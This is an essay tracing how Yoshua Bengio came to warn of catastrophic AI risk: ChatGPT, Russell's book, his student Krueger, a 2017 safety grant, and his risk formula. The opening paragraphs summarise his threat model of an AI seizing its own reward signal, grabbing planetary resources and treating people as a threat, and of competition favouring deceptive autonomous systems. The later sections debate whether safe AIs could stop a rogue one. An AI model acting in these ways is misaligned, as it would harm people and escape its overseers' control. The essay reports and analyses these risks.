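The second is accident. A company or an army might give a system more autonomy to beat its rivals, and the system might adopt a harmful subgoal, such as taking over most of the planet's resources for computing. It might also learn to cheat by seizing control of its own reward, and then treat people as a threat to its supply of reward. Bengio compared this to a company lobbying for laws that raise its profits but benefit nobody else. Competition could also favour systems that are more autonomous and better at deceiving people, even if nobody intended it.

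His recommendations had also become much stronger. He now proposed banning autonomy and agency in AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and slowing the riskiest research through national laws and international treaties. The safest AI he could imagine would understand the world but have no goals in it. He rejected a world government with constant surveillance, which he thought would protect its own power and might not prevent rogue AI.

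Bengio had said much of this before. The scenario involving malice extends the fear of misuse he had described to Knight in 2016, and he had used the comparison with companies in the 2019 debate. The larger change was that he now believed people could lose control of AI soon enough to justify slowing down. He thanked David Krueger, his former student, among others, for comments on a draft. This connects the essay with the people who had worked on safety at Mila, but it doesn't show who first persuaded him.

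### Would other AIs stop a rogue one?

In the comments on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a reader argued that Bengio had left out an important step. By the time anyone can build a rogue superhuman AI, people will probably have other very capable AIs to help them, and the rogue would have to defeat those too. The reader had heard this objection more than any other from sceptics who accept that human-level AI is possible. LeCun had made a similar point to Bengio in 2019. Another reader replied that the defending AIs would have to be safe themselves, which might make them more limited than the rogue.

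A month after the essay, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published a formula that helps to show how much depends on this. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given A, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic aim.
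- *C*: given A, someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is roughly

$$P_A \times \left[1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\right] \times (1-P_D)$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If A, B and C are each 50 per cent likely, the risk is about 19 per cent when D is also 50 per cent, and about 0.4 per cent when D is 99 per cent. Two people could agree on everything in the essay and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 50 because one of them trusts the defences. The wording of D is a little unfair to the objection, since "existing" defences seems to exclude protective AIs that nobody has built yet.

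Bengio agreed that a large and varied group of safe AIs, about as intelligent as the rogue AI, should help to counter it, but he replied that people would first need to learn how to build safe AIs. He also thought the safe AIs might not match the rogue's intelligence. He was most worried that someone would find a better algorithm, run it on the huge computing resources already available, and suddenly have a system far more intelligent than any other. He thought society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow enough.

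This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a sudden jump in ability, which the essay had not established. Bengio argued that uncertainty was itself a reason for caution, and he didn't claim to know that a jump would happen. He gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. He also wanted international organisations to develop a safe superhuman AI that could protect people if someone built a rogue one despite the treaties.

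By autumn 2026 Bengio seems to have held publicly that the danger was still serious but that a technical solution was possible. In October 2025 Fortune quoted him as saying that even a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as extinction was "not acceptable". The Singju Post (2026) introduced a February interview with him by describing his move from deep anxiety to a more optimistic focus on AI that is "safe by design", which is the kind of AI LawZero is trying to build.

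## What Bengio and others later said changed his mind

Bengio said that ChatGPT changed his mind because it made human-level AI seem years away rather than decades. He gave this account in an essay and an interview in 2023, and again in an open letter in 2026. He also named Stuart Russell's work as an earlier influence, but did not mention the 2017 grant in the essay or the interview. People who had talked to him before the grant thought his views had started to shift by 2016 or 2017, and credited a student and a conference.

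### Bengio's account

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that for most of a research career that began in 1986, he thought only about the science. His results were so far from human abilities that he gave little thought to how people might misuse them. That changed about ten years before the essay, as companies took up deep learning. He listed his work since then on AI's effects on society, including the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and leading a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership from 2020 to 2022. He left out a safety project that he led from 2017, which would have fitted the list quite well.

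In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which made him more aware of existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested" what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was good for the world on balance, if governments banned autonomous weapons and regulated against discrimination. He kept working on what he calls system 2 abilities, the slow, deliberate reasoning that neural networks were bad at.

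Bengio gave several reasons for having put the worry aside. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. Society would get large benefits long before the danger arrived. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current methods, which made safety mechanisms for it hard to design. This last reason is odd coming from the leader of a four-year safety project, since it suggests that much of the project's work would be premature.

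When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its basic design was probably the same and OpenAI seemed only to have used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that existing systems lacked, and he had spent over two years on a training method that might supply them. If larger models had closed part of the gap without those ingredients, and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could be near.

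He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Earlier in 2023 he had given the same range for superhuman AI with 95 per cent confidence, so the exact figures probably don't mean much. He saw little difference between the two milestones because computers can share what they learn far faster than people, whose speech by his figure carries only about 39 bits a second.

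The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Bengio that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Bengio said that Russell's book had made him see that building safe AI was "not so easy", and that once his timeline changed, the conclusion followed like "one plus one equals two". This is a good explanation of why the book alone did so little. Bengio needed to believe both that the problem was hard and that time was short, since a hard problem can wait if there is a century to solve it, and a short deadline is less frightening if the problem is easy.

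He also changed his view of how much proof a warning needs. In the essay he retold a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction and that the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio now agreed with Szilard about how to act, though he still wanted scientists to avoid claims they couldn't support. He also criticised people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, which is roughly what he had done when he spoke to Ford in 2018.

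In the essay, Bengio wrote that it was painful to think his work might contribute to something greatly destructive, and that his 20-month-old grandchild was very present in his thoughts. The child must have been born around the end of 2021, most of a year before ChatGPT was released, so having a grandchild probably explains how strongly Bengio felt about the danger better than it explains when he began to see it. He also denied telling the BBC, or anyone else in the media, that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful.

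### How the story became sharper

By October 2026 Bengio was judging himself more harshly. In an open letter that the news site Transformer published as *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He called this motivated reasoning, saying he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time.

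Most of this was already in the 2023 essay, in gentler words. The two accounts differ more in how quickly his mind changed. In 2023 he wrote that his concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring". In the letter he wrote of ChatGPT's release, "At that moment, it felt like I had no choice." The 2023 version is probably closer to what happened. The letter asks employees of the leading AI companies to consider leaving their jobs, and a sudden realisation is more persuasive for that purpose than several months of reading and second thoughts.

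The 2023 accounts slightly overstate how much Bengio's timeline changed. When Lovely suggested that his estimate had moved from 20 to 100 years down to 5 to 20, Bengio agreed. But in June 2019 he had told Takahashi that human-level AI could be ten years away or a hundred. Compared with that answer, the near end of his range only halved, from ten years to five, while the far end fell from a hundred years to twenty. He already thought human-level AI might come fairly soon, and the main change in 2023 was that he stopped thinking it might take a very long time.

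The other is alignment. Bengio told Lovely that ten years earlier, or perhaps even five (2018), he might have said that people would simply build intelligent machines to do what they wanted. But in 2017 he already thought it was too strong to promise that alignment could be "assured". He seems to have forgotten, or at least passed over, how much of the problem he understood by then.

Neither discrepancy overturns his account. He did tell Ford that he wasn't concerned, and none of his public statements from before 2023 was nearly as strong as the warnings he gave that year. But the discrepancies are a reason to be careful with his later statements about how little he had thought about safety, including those that bear on the grant.

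### What the people around him remembered

David Krueger was worried about AI before he arrived in Montreal. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had gone to study under Bengio hoping to learn that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but had found that nobody was really thinking about it. Krueger brought up human extinction from AI at every chance he got, although he said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

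Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree, and Krueger then did his doctorate at Mila with Aaron Courville. In 2016, Krueger commented in the forum thread *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* that he had discussed the subject with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". The comment is useful evidence because it is a firsthand account written at the time, and it predates the grant.

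How far Bengio had moved is much less clear. Krueger wrote that LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known deep learning researcher, had moved too, yet LeCun was still dismissing Russell's argument three years later, so "moved" may mean only that all three had become less dismissive. Krueger had spent years trying to persuade his colleagues, which gave him some reason to see progress. When another commenter asked about it six years later, the reply was that attitudes had kept shifting at about the expected rate or slightly faster, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had helped. That exchange was about prominent researchers in general, so it is only weak evidence of what Bengio thought between 2019 and 2023.

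A year after Krueger's comment, people discussed the new grant in *Mila gets a grant for AI safety research*. One recalled Bengio being "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" at a 2014 conference, and credited the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference with changing his mind. Another wrote that Krueger ran AI safety meetups at Mila and had played "a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested.

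These are passing forum remarks by people who mostly wanted the news to be good. The first commenter had, by this account, spoken to Bengio once and was guessing about what had happened since. The second didn't say how they knew about Krueger's role. Still, the memory of a dismissive Bengio in 2014 fits Krueger's description of the laboratory, and Bengio told Conn in 2017 that the conference had been very useful. He also partly confirmed Krueger's role, though in a less flattering way, when he told Lovely that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions for a decade and that "I didn't really pay too much attention to this."

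### Five possible causes

The recollections and Bengio's own account are easier to reconcile if he changed his mind twice. By 2017 he had stopped dismissing AI safety and thought it worth studying, and in 2023 he came to think it urgent. The second change is the one that needs explaining, so the table shows how well each possible cause accounts for it.

| Possible cause | Does the timing fit? | Does Bengio name it? | Was the 2023 change likely without it? |
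|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and other students | Only as preparation, since the conversations began years earlier | Yes, but he says he paid Krueger little attention | Probably |
| The 2017 conference | Only as preparation | In 2017, but not in his 2023 accounts | Probably |
| The 2017 grant | Only as preparation, since the last money was due by about 2021 | No | Very probably |
| Russell's book, 2019 | Partly, since the alarm came about four years later | Yes, in the essay and the interview | Probably, though perhaps more slowly |
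| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes, within months | Yes, in all his accounts | Probably not in 2023 |

The last column is a matter of judgement, but Hinton is a useful comparison. He is of the same generation and standing as Bengio and had no part in the Montreal grant, yet he began warning that AI could drive humanity extinct at about the same time, in spring 2023. Bengio drew on one of Hinton's talks from that May in explaining his own change of mind. The grant therefore probably wasn't necessary for Bengio to reach this view.

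ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation either, because nearly every AI researcher saw it and most did not become alarmed. Bengio guessed, with a laugh, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1 per cent to perhaps 5 per cent. Something had made him more ready than most to become alarmed. Russell's book is the best candidate because Bengio names it and says what it taught him. Krueger is a reasonable second, since people can absorb an argument over years without feeling that they are paying attention to it.

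Bengio's silence about the grant is only moderate evidence that it didn't change his mind. He was open about other influences, including a former student whose warnings he was embarrassed to have ignored. But people rarely thank a funder for their opinions, and a critic could have used the grant to suggest that somebody had paid for his. When he explains his change of mind in the 2026 letter, he again credits ChatGPT and doesn't mention funding.

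### Why the funder reported agreement

These accounts are hard to reconcile with the "significant overlap" that Open Philanthropy reported in 2017. Bengio wrote in 2023 that in those years he thought it was good that some people studied AI safety but was "quite content" to continue his own research. He also wrote that he "started reading more about AI safety" in 2023, nearly six years after he took on a project on the subject.

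Perhaps he supported the research without fearing the outcome. This best fits what he told Ford and how the grant worked, since the head of a large laboratory could lead the project and leave most of the safety work to his students. In that case, some of the "others" he assumed would find the fixes may have been his own students.

Open Philanthropy may also have overestimated how much Bengio agreed with it, since he was applying for money and both sides had reasons to emphasize their agreement. But it planned years of talks to reach a better understanding with him, so it probably didn't think he already agreed with it about everything.

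The third possibility is that Bengio exaggerates his earlier indifference, as he seems to have done with his timeline and his view of alignment. That probably explains part of the conflict. In 2017 he was interested enough to propose his own research directions to the funder, which is more than "content to continue" suggests. But he can't have been very worried, given how he spoke to Ford a year later, and he was probably less worried than the funder's readers might have assumed.

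### Indirect ways the grant could have mattered

If Bengio's alarm depended on already knowing that safety was a hard problem, anything that taught him this before 2023 could have contributed to it, even if he doesn't remember it.

The grant could most obviously have influenced Bengio through his students. With more people working on safety in his laboratory, he would have heard more arguments about it. But the only student anyone names is Krueger, who had been talking to Bengio for years and was running safety meetups when the forum discussed the grant. The order of events suggests that Krueger helped interest Bengio in safety and that this interest then helped bring in the money. Bengio thanked fifteen people at the end of the 2023 essay, including Krueger, but did not say whether the grant had supported any of them.

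If researchers feared that talking about extinction would hurt their careers, a well-funded project under Bengio's name might also have made the subject more respectable, and made it safer for students to choose it and to press him on it. This is perhaps the most plausible indirect effect of the grant, though it is also the hardest to check. Krueger did not mention the grant to the parliamentary committee, and he said the taboo lasted for most of his time in the field, so any effect on it was probably limited.

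There is slightly better evidence for contact with safety researchers outside Montreal. Open Philanthropy seems to have published no notes of its planned talks with Bengio, but the relationship lasted. The 2021 project on AI consciousness that Open Philanthropy funded at Mila was a collaboration with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had long studied existential risk. That shows continued contact between institutions, but not that anyone changed Bengio's mind.

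The grant may even have delayed Bengio's alarm. He says he used to assume that others would solve the problem before it was too late, and a funded safety project at his own institute would have made that easier to believe. This is only a guess, but it fits his description of motivated reasoning at least as well as the idea that the grant made him worry.
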